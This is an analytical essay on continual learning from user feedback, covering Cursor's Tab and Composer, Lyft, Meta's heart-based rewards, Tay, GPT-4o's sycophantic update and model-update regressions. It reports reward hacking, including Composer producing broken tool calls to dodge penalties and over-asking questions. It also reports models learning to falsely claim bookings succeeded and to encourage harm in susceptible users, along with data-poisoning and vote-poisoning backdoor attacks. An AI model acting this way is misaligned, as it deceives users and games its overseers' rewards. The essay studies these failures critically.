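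Lyft chose a fairly simple formula for its estimates because its engineers considered neural networks too opaque to learn in real time in such a critical part of the business. Even so, an early version overlooked some complications of the market and made poor matches in a fair number of cases. Sébastien Martin, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) that with reinforcement learning "you give away a lot of control". For example, he said, a pricing team running its own experiment needs everything else to stay constant, and a matcher that keeps changing makes the results hard to interpret.

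### Cursor Tab

Cursor, the company behind the Composer model, also makes Tab, a program that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' reactions. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

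$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so a program that maximizes its reward will make a suggestion only if it estimates the chance of acceptance at 25% or more.

The model varies its behaviour at random, and training then makes rewarded actions more likely and penalized ones less likely. This exploration happens on real users, in a service that handles over 400 million requests a day. Each training step needs reactions to the current model, because reactions to its predecessor no longer give a correct gradient. Cursor therefore has to release a checkpoint and collect new data before the next step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. As with Composer, this is strictly speaking very fast retraining.

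The company reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. The benefit is fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. Jackson and colleagues give no test design or margin of error. They compare the model with its predecessor, so, as with Lyft, the figures don't show how a frozen copy would have done.

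### The argument for never stopping

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) criticize the usual practice of training a reinforcement learning system and then keeping its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, fixed. They argue that the best system never stops learning if three conditions hold. The world must be too complex for the system to represent or master in a limited period of training. It must also keep changing, because of the system's own actions, outside events, new goals or situations that never came up in training. And a usable reward must remain available after release. They cite both Lyft and Cursor Tab in support.

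They accept that the conclusion fails where a premise does. A program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn, for example.

The claim about complexity is plausible for ride-hailing or programming, where no training set covers everything. But a system that falls short of the best possible policy does not necessarily improve by learning more. Noise kept moving the learner with a step size of 0.5 away from the correct value of 10, and new learning can also displace old. Behdin and colleagues define the best system as the one that scores highest among those available, and they note that which system is best depends on the policies and learning rules considered. Their conclusion therefore applies to the best learner a designer could build, and a particular learner may still do worse than a frozen system.

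A system could also adapt without changing its weights. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay, considers whether an LLM could keep six months of work experience in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. The essay argues that this is not a lasting solution, because the stored text cannot keep growing with every user and because the most valuable lessons emerge only in use and should be stored in the weights. Behdin and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a limited context is enough.

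Two decades of spam make it hard to dispute that the world changes, but the case for continual learning depends on how fast it changes, since monthly retraining may be enough for slow drift. Behdin and colleagues reply that retraining is itself a form of continual learning. They object mainly that people usually decide when to retrain, which limits the system to what those people know, and they would let the system decide instead. This leaves a much narrower disagreement, about who decides when to retrain. Their advice to practitioners is more cautious than their thesis. They recommend continual learning if feedback continues after release, performance declines without intervention, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient.

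The paper tests this premise with a program that must raise a simulated pendulum and keep it upright while friction builds up in the joint. Over 250,000 steps, the program that kept learning stayed close to its best performance, while copies frozen along the way got worse as the friction grew. The pattern recurred across 30 runs. Without the added friction, copies frozen later in training did as well as the program that kept learning. The experiment shows that a fixed policy can fail when conditions change, but the researchers chose how fast the friction grew, and they concede that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

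The pendulum's reward is calculated directly from its true angle and speed and the force applied, so it is never wrong. Outside a simulation, the assumption that the reward is always right is the most doubtful one. Suppose the faulty sensor in the earlier example reports 100 every time, while the true value stays at 10. After ten readings, the slow learner's estimate is off by about 59 and the fast learner's by about 90, while a frozen estimate would still be correct. Neither learner's regret would reveal the error, because it is calculated from the same faulty readings.

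Even accurate data can mislead a system that learns from it. DiDi's fares include temporary discounts and promotions, so its program learns from a running average of prices instead of the raw fare, and adapts more slowly as a result. Cursor's reward is based on whether a programmer pressed a key to accept a suggestion, which is decent evidence that the suggestion was convenient but much weaker evidence that the code was secure. A system can also learn to exploit differences between the reward and what its developers wanted.

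Behdin and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a degraded sensor could corrupt the learning signal, and they limit their position to cases where the reward "exists and can be trusted". They name click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback that many companies fail to use. These numbers are reliable as counts, but they may not reliably measure what a company or its users want, and the case for constant learning depends on whether they do.

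Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative", even if developers can test them thoroughly before release, because they either deteriorate as the world changes or need people to step in, and both carry risks. They give the example of a robot arm that repeats one task and slowly loses accuracy as its joints wear out. This is a fair argument against the view that freezing a system removes the risk, but it doesn't show that a system that keeps learning is safer. Their cases don't show that either. Lyft reported on driver availability, cancellations, ratings and revenue, and Cursor on the number and acceptance of suggestions, but neither set of results includes a measure of safety.

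The harm a mistake can do also differs between applications. A bad suggestion in Cursor Tab distracts a programmer for a moment, and a bad match at Lyft delays a passenger by a few minutes, so both companies can let a program explore. A robot arm working next to people can't safely experiment as much, even though its joints wear out and it may need to adapt. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and fallback policies that operators can activate if a learner behaves unexpectedly. A fallback helps only if the operators know how it will behave, which in practice probably means using a version that has stopped learning.

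## What a system learns from its users' feedback

Cursor Tab's reward goes up when a programmer accepts a suggestion, even if the code contains a security hole. Developers who train a system on users' reactions always face some version of this problem, because a reaction is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for something hard to measure. One way to write the reward for an answer is

$$r = v + e$$

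where $v$ is what the answer was really worth to the user and $e$ is everything else that affected the reward, such as the answer's tone or a fault in the logging. The training program receives only the total. If $e$ is easier to raise than $v$, most of the "improvement" will be in $e$.

A spam filter that learns from its users' feedback can go wrong for different reasons. If it loses a point whenever its user corrects it, it can avoid corrections by moving messages to a folder the user never opens. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A spammer can also open a hundred accounts and use them to mark his own advertisements as legitimate. And an honest user can mark a scam letter as legitimate because he believes it. A better reward formula deals with the hidden folder, and checks on new accounts hinder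 the spammer, but neither helps with the honest user's mistake.

### Cursor's Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and two colleagues at Cursor, describes how the company trains it on what programmers do next. Software on the user's side records reactions to Composer's work, usually within an hour of an edit, and Cursor converts them into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current checkpoint. The training program calculates a change to all the weights, and Cursor runs automated tests on the new checkpoint and releases it if they show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, training needs reactions to the current model. Older reactions make training more likely to strengthen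 a habit past the point where it helps.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task has a 390-character description and requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two well-known public tests. These tasks are closer to real work than most benchmarks, but they can only reveal regressions on the kind of work those engineers do.

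Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

Jackson and colleagues say more about two cases of reward hacking. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. An example with invented numbers shows how this habit could arise without intention, although Jackson and colleagues say that it was deliberate. If a satisfied user is worth +1 and a dissatisfied one −1, a genuine attempt at a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time scores 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, on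 average. A broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Training therefore makes genuine attempts less likely on such tasks. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, other responses, including the broken call, become more likely without ever being rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so that they score −1, which is worse than the average for any attempt with some chance of success.

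In the other, subtler case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and a response that only asks a question contains no edit to penalize. Some of these questions are useful, since programmers' requests are often ambiguous, but the reward function never penalized asking too many, and the share of responses with edits started to fall steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilized.

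This second habit could also have raised one of the A/B figures, the share of edits that survive in the code. Suppose 95% of edits survive on 80 easy requests and 50% survive on 20 risky ones. If Composer edits every time, 86 of 100 edits survive. If it asks a question instead of editing on half of the risky requests, 81 of 90 survive. The survival rate rises to 90%, although users get five fewer lasting edits. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's result, but the survival rate alone cannot rule it out.

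### Do real users make cheating easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues concede that learning from live use gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, and their objections alert developers to the flaw. If the reward captures what users want, they write, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

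That is true, but it is unclear whether the condition holds. Cursor's cases also give the argument less support than one might expect. Staff caught the clarifying questions by watching the share of edits, and the broken calls lasted because Cursor had thrown away the examples in which users might have shown their annoyance. People can also watch for odd habits in simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes such training, in which Composer started to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use no tool but the command line, and the team added rewards to correct these habits.

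A live experiment at Meta provides a better test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's message a heart. They used its predictions as a reward for training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot, trained with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the heart prediction, using at least a million real prompts for each.

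| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 said goodbye when a user had only greeted it. The version with a weight of 0.3 said "bye" again and again to a user who was typing gibberish. That version also received the most hearts. The researchers found the hack by reading the chatbot's answers, not from users' ratings.

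(The smaller gain in hearts is rather uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from under 1% to nearly 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one person may send many.)

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. But this correlation comes from ordinary conversations and may not hold once a company trains its chatbot to get more hearts. Their heart predictor was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

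Cursor's argument therefore works for faults that users notice and dislike. A programmer whose program crashes has reason to complain, but one who gets working code with a hidden security flaw does not, and neither does someone who enjoys a friendly goodbye.

### Tay

Users can also try to make a system behave badly. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft says in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. But within 24 hours, a group of users got Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. By then, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, too often for anyone to have checked each message first.

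People often cite Tay as a case of online learning gone wrong, but the public evidence for this is thin. On launch day, Fortune (2016) repeated Microsoft's claims that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to individual users. The first claim could describe online learning or engineers later retraining Tay on the collected chats. The second sounds more like stored notes than online learning. After the attack, Microsoft blamed "a vulnerability in Tay" in a statement but didn't say what it was, and a spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

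eWeek reported that Tay first parroted users and then produced offensive posts of its own. Parroting requires no learning at all. The original posts are more suggestive, but a chatbot with fixed weights can also produce offensive text if its training data contained some or if a user leads it there within a conversation. So it is possible that Tay's weights changed during those hours, but nothing Microsoft published establishes it. The case is better evidence about testing. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse and still missed the one that a hostile crowd found in a day.

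### How little poisoned data it takes

In later experiments on *data poisoning*, the planting of examples in training data to change a model's behaviour, the models clearly learned from the attack. Anthropic, with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The attack worked reliably with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

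A larger body of clean text does not dilute the poison, probably because clean text hardly ever contains the phrase, so training on it does nothing to counteract the planted documents. In the earlier example of the faulty sensor, by contrast, accurate readings gradually repaired the damage from a false one. The full paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), reports the same pattern for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, so the result is relevant to any company that updates its models often. But gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless target, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more dangerous behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

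Unlike the attacker in these experiments, who writes the training documents, a chatbot's users can only choose their prompts and vote on the answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user, with only prompts and votes, could make a model assert false facts to other users, repeat invented financial news or write insecure code. The result casts doubt on developers' two reasons for considering such votes low-risk, which were that thousands of honest votes should outweigh a few malicious ones and that votes affect a model's style more than its knowledge.

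To see how far votes could change a model's knowledge, they also placed false claims directly in the feedback data. The model then chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice tests, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A developer who checked each update only with general tests would probably have approved this one.

The models were small, though, with about 7 billion parameters, and in the main experiments 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. A single user of a popular chatbot would contribute a far smaller share. Hillel and colleagues point to the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which suggests that size may not protect a large service. Nobody has shown this for votes on a system with millions of users. (An attacker may not need to change the weights at all if an agent keeps stored notes that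 outsiders can influence.)

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that many users had liked. The update made GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of honesty. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, says that the update combined several changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the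 main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can combine to reward flattery. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the reward, the honest answer still earns more, 0.88 to 0.74. Now suppose some other change raises the flattering answer's main score to 0.9. Without user ratings, the honest answer again earns more, 1.0 to 0.9. But with both changes, the flattering answer earns more, 0.90 to 0.88, and training will favour it.

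How much the ratings contributed is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report any tests in which it removed the changes one at a time.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because the A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

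The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which was quicker than replacing the weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a sense this supports Cursor's argument, since two days of real use revealed what the tests had missed. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, and the users in the A/B test had given no warning of the problem.

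OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than a thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy, and people's preferences may change in the meantime, partly because of the chatbot.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. Flattery and broken tool calls differ little in training, since both raise $e$. But nobody wanted broken tool calls, so Cursor could simply penalize them, whereas penalizing flattery requires someone to decide that users are wrong to like it. The survey also reports that larger models tend to be more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

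### Training on simulated approval

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied how far such training could change a model's behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other LLMs. The conversations were therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

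Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted that encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy talks more realistic by assuming that most users would rate harmful encouragement badly. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it, the model learned to identify those users and treated the others well. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one with anyone else. Encouraging everybody then scores 0.02 − 0.98, or −0.96, per user, encouraging nobody scores 0, and encouraging only the susceptible users scores +0.02. The last policy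 is the best available, but a company that looks at average ratings would see only a slight improvement.

Two remedies did not work well. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harm only a little. Having another LLM remove harmful conversations from the data helped more in some settings, but in the booking conversations it led to subtler behaviour, in which the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original model's. Added safety training sometimes improved the scores without removing the harm.

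The obvious weakness is that the users were simulated. The researchers chose which behaviour these users would reward, and in the main version the text about susceptible users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the targeting also appeared without such descriptions. The researchers concede that the set-up for risky advice was unrealistic, but argue that a very small minority of real people rating this way would be enough. This is plausible, but the experiment assumes it.

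*Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of AI agents, partly because they are too polite. Telling them to say "please" and "thank you" less was enough to move 11 of 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. The study is about how well agents complete tasks, so it doesn't refute Williams and colleagues, but it is a reason not to read their rates of harm as forecasts. It also supports Cursor's reason for learning from real programmers.

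Meta's experiment used real people, and its results are milder. Han and colleagues found a more cheerful tone, lower helpfulness and some decline in their safety score, but reported nothing like the encouragement of drug use. But they kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety throughout, and limited how far the model could move from its starting point. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where the vulnerable users that Williams and colleagues had in mind are probably more common. An average over a million prompts would not show whether the chatbot treated a few of those users differently.

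Williams and colleagues think that to find such behaviour, evaluators must check the model's answers in the kinds of conversation it was trained on, since other prompts may never trigger it. Even then, the LLMs they used as judges often missed the subtler cases. Outside evaluators usually can't see those conversations, so for a system like ChatGPT or Composer only the company can make this check.

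## Retraining and what a new version can lose

Companies sometimes retrain models because of users' reactions, but a more ordinary reason is that models tend to become less accurate as their training data ages. A new version usually restores average accuracy, but it can fail on cases that the old version handled correctly, and the average doesn't reveal these failures.

### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how four standard types of model, ranging from a linear formula to a neural network, aged on 32 datasets. The datasets covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time, and divided the later error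 by the error at the time of training. Models got worse with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

Vela and colleagues do not state how much worse a model had to get to count as ageing, so the figure shows how common ageing is but little about how bad it is. The models predict numbers such as tomorrow's temperature, and none is a language model. However, the researchers left out datasets with abrupt changes, where failure would have been least surprising. *Dyport*, a benchmark for programs that generate biomedical hypotheses, provides some support, since every model trained on data up to 2015 got gradually worse on tests from 2016 to 2022.

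Some models aged suddenly. On one weather dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Other models kept a low median error while their worst predictions got much worse.

The weather example shows that two models can react very differently to the same drift in the data, so an operator can't tell from the data alone when a model needs replacing. But Vela and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that drift cannot fully explain ageing. A frozen model is a fixed function, so its expected error can change only if the distribution of inputs and correct answers changes. Something in the data must therefore have changed, even if a graph of it looked normal.

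### On a schedule or on a trigger

The simplest policy is to retrain at fixed intervals. If a hospital retrains every January and its model breaks down in February, it has a bad model for eleven months. Shorter intervals reduce this delay, but each retraining costs money and can introduce new mistakes even if nothing in the world has changed.

The developers also have to decide how much history to include. When Vela and colleagues trained the weather network on three months of data instead of a full year, its errors rose and fell more strongly with the seasons. A longer history avoids this but contains more outdated examples. (Newer data has its own problem, because some of it may reflect the old model's influence on people.)

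The alternative is to retrain when a measurement crosses a threshold. A trigger based on data drift can raise false alarms. For example, one hospital model's error hardly changed for several years despite a downward drift in the patient data. Such a trigger can also miss real failures, as it probably would have with the weather network.

A trigger based on errors measures what the operator cares about, but it needs correct answers, which may come late. If a program predicts that a patient will not return to hospital within 30 days, nobody can confirm this for 30 days. Random variation causes a further delay. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 12%. With $n$ labelled cases, the measured rate has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/n}$. The two-point rise therefore equals two standard errors only after around 900 labelled cases, which take a month to collect at 30 a day.

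Vela and colleagues did not test retraining policies against each other, so we can't tell from their results which is better. A reasonable compromise is to retrain on a fixed schedule, with an error trigger for emergencies. Vela and colleagues report that healthcare and other high-risk industries have mostly avoided automatic retraining, because the new model may lose some of what the old one had learned or simply perform worse.

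### A better average with new mistakes

Suppose an old version gets 90 of 100 test cases right and a new version gets 92. The new version fails on 5 cases that used to work and gains 7 others:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 85 | 5 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 3 |

The two totals are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 8 new failures, so the developers have to compare the versions case by case to find the actual number.

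Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such a failure a *negative flip* and define the negative flip rate as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{ and } \ \hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer to case $i$, $\hat y_i$ is a version's answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example the rate is 5%. Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which would give 5/90, or 5.6%, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

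Yan and colleagues trained the same small image-recognition network, ResNet-18, twice on the same data. The two networks had almost the same error rate, 30.24% and 30.29%. Yet the second misclassified some images that the first had classified correctly, and these made up 6.44% of the test set. Replacing the first network with the second would barely change the error rate but would introduce new mistakes on about one image in sixteen.

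This happens because training minimizes average error, and many different sets of weights reach nearly the same average while making mistakes on different images. Random differences between training runs determine which set the network ends up with.

An upgrade that lowers the overall error rate can still introduce new errors. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 lowered the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, a net gain of 4.39 points. ResNet-50 corrected ResNet-18's errors on 9.28% of the images but misclassified another 4.89% that ResNet-18 had classified correctly.

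The researchers reduced the number of flips by penalizing the new network during training for departing from the old one's outputs, most heavily on images the old network got right. In the upgrade to ResNet-50, this lowered the flip rate to 2.90% but raised the error rate from 25.85% to 26.32%, losing about a tenth of the upgrade's gain in accuracy. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for both the old and the new version lowered the flip rate further, to 1.64%, and also lowered the error rate, but it took 16 times as much computation. A later method, *ELODI* (2022), aims for the same benefit while running only one network. The paper also reports that the new model makes some of these mistakes with high confidence, so checking only borderline cases would miss them.

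An update can also make a system easier to attack. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of a negative flip to robustness. For instance, a new spam filter might still catch "viagra" but miss "v.ia.g.ra", which the old filter caught.

A new version that gives 92 correct answers is better than an old one that gave 90, even if it makes some new mistakes, provided that all mistakes are equally serious and nobody has adapted to the old version. But Yan and colleagues point out that classifiers are usually part of larger systems, and the rest of the system may depend on the old version's behaviour. The people who use the system may also depend on that behaviour.

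### People who know the old version

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a game. Paid online workers judged whether objects of various shapes, colours and sizes were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin made a recommendation each time. Accepting a correct recommendation earned the worker 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The worker could instead have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing.

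Marvin's recommendations were right 80% of the time at first. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, so a worker who always accepted would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. A worker who knew every case where Marvin failed would accept only the correct recommendations and earn 3.2 cents per object on average.

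Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new Marvin failed only on objects where the old one had also failed, and their results improved. For others, it failed on objects the old one had got right. These teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because the workers had to learn its weaknesses again.

This can happen because a worker gains 4 cents for accepting a good recommendation but loses 16 for accepting a bad one. In the worst case, the new Marvin is always right about blue squares and makes all its mistakes on objects where the worker trusts it. A worker who still follows the old rule then accepts 65 good and 15 bad recommendations out of 100, and earns 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents per object instead of 3.2.

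The game exaggerates the problem in some ways. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work, and they generated the correct answers at random so that workers could not become experts. A doctor might know enough medicine to notice that a recommendation makes no sense, but may also see far fewer clear results than a worker who learns the outcome after every round.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates by training classifiers on 200 real examples and then on 5,000. They measured the share of the old version's correct answers that the new one also got right. When they used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict deaths in hospital, this share was only 40%, although the new version was better overall. In five other tests it ranged from 53% to 76%. These figures are probably pessimistic, because a jump from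 200 to 5,000 examples is much larger than most updates.

Their remedy was to count errors more heavily in training if the old version had got the case right. On their datasets, developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues got poor results when they tried the same formula on images. It lowered the flip rate from 6.44% to 5.72% on one set of images and raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on another. It may work better for small models than for large ones, but there is no guarantee that it will work for a new system.

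Telling users what has changed would also help, but developers often don't know. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this *update opacity*. In his example, a doctor enters identical data for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor can't find out why they differ. The same thing can happen without any visible update if the doctor works at two hospitals that each retrain their copy of a program on their own patients.

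Hatherley notes that teams recover once people have learned the new version's weaknesses, so the danger is greatest just after an update. This may be acceptable if updates come once a year. But users of a product that changes every few hours, such as Cursor's Composer, may never have time to learn where a particular version fails.

### Regressions between language models

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early study of this problem in chatbots, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It reported that much less of GPT-4's code ran without edits in June than in March, and that the model had become much worse at recognizing prime numbers.

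The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had confused a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors. The original prime test contained only prime numbers, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would seem to have lost the ability to identify primes, even if it never had it. They were right about ability, but software that ran GPT-4's code directly would still have stopped working.

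These models are long out of date, but newer ones regress too. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used LLMs to judge how relevant a text is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed, changed only the model version, and compared the grades with human ones. With a fairly simple prompt, they found these regressions:

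| Update | Pairs of query and text that flipped from right to wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |

Such rates are consistent with the other numbers only if they are shares of all pairs, although Yu and colleagues describe them as shares of the old version's correct answers. GPT-4o Mini graded about 58% of all pairs correctly, so GPT-5 Mini was wrong on nearly half of the pairs its predecessor got right.

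Narayanan and Kapoor's objection partly applies here too. On the 2019 test set, GPT-5 Mini's share of exactly correct grades was 35.63%, down from 55.80%, but the correlation between its grades and the human ones fell only from 0.609 to 0.557. It still ranked texts in roughly the same way and had mostly shifted its boundaries between grades. With a more elaborate prompt, which has the model answer a fixed set of questions about each text, GPT-5 Mini did better than GPT-4o Mini. So the update made the model worse at grading with a prompt that had suited the old version, rather than worse at grading in general. This is still a problem for anyone who switches to the new model and keeps the old prompt.

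Formatting explains little of the loss in Gemini Flash, the only model family where the researchers looked for causes. With the simple prompt, they attributed 4.6% of regressions to formatting and 31.3% to too much emphasis on a single aspect of the text. An LLM classified the regressions, and the researchers checked only 50 cases by hand. Random variation is also unlikely to explain the loss, because three repeated runs of each Gemini model gave almost identical averages.

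On questions with a definite answer, the evidence comes from smaller models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by between 4 and 29 percentage points, yet each update caused negative flips. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen 2.5 had chosen the blue whale and Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. In a problem about a teacher with five classes every weekday, Qwen 3 counted the five classes once instead of five times. (The researchers had switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so it might have avoided some of these mistakes in normal use.)

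Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the flips so that a program could send risky questions to the old version. The new model's confidence was the best guide for multiple-choice questions, and comparing the two models often helped with code, but no signal worked in every case. In three examples, they sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. Only one produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old version also got wrong some questions that the new one would have answered correctly. The old version is therefore useful as a backup, but developers still need a way to decide when to use it.

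### Forgetting

Negative flips can occur between two networks that were trained separately. When developers continue to train an existing network, flips can also result from *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities through training on something new.

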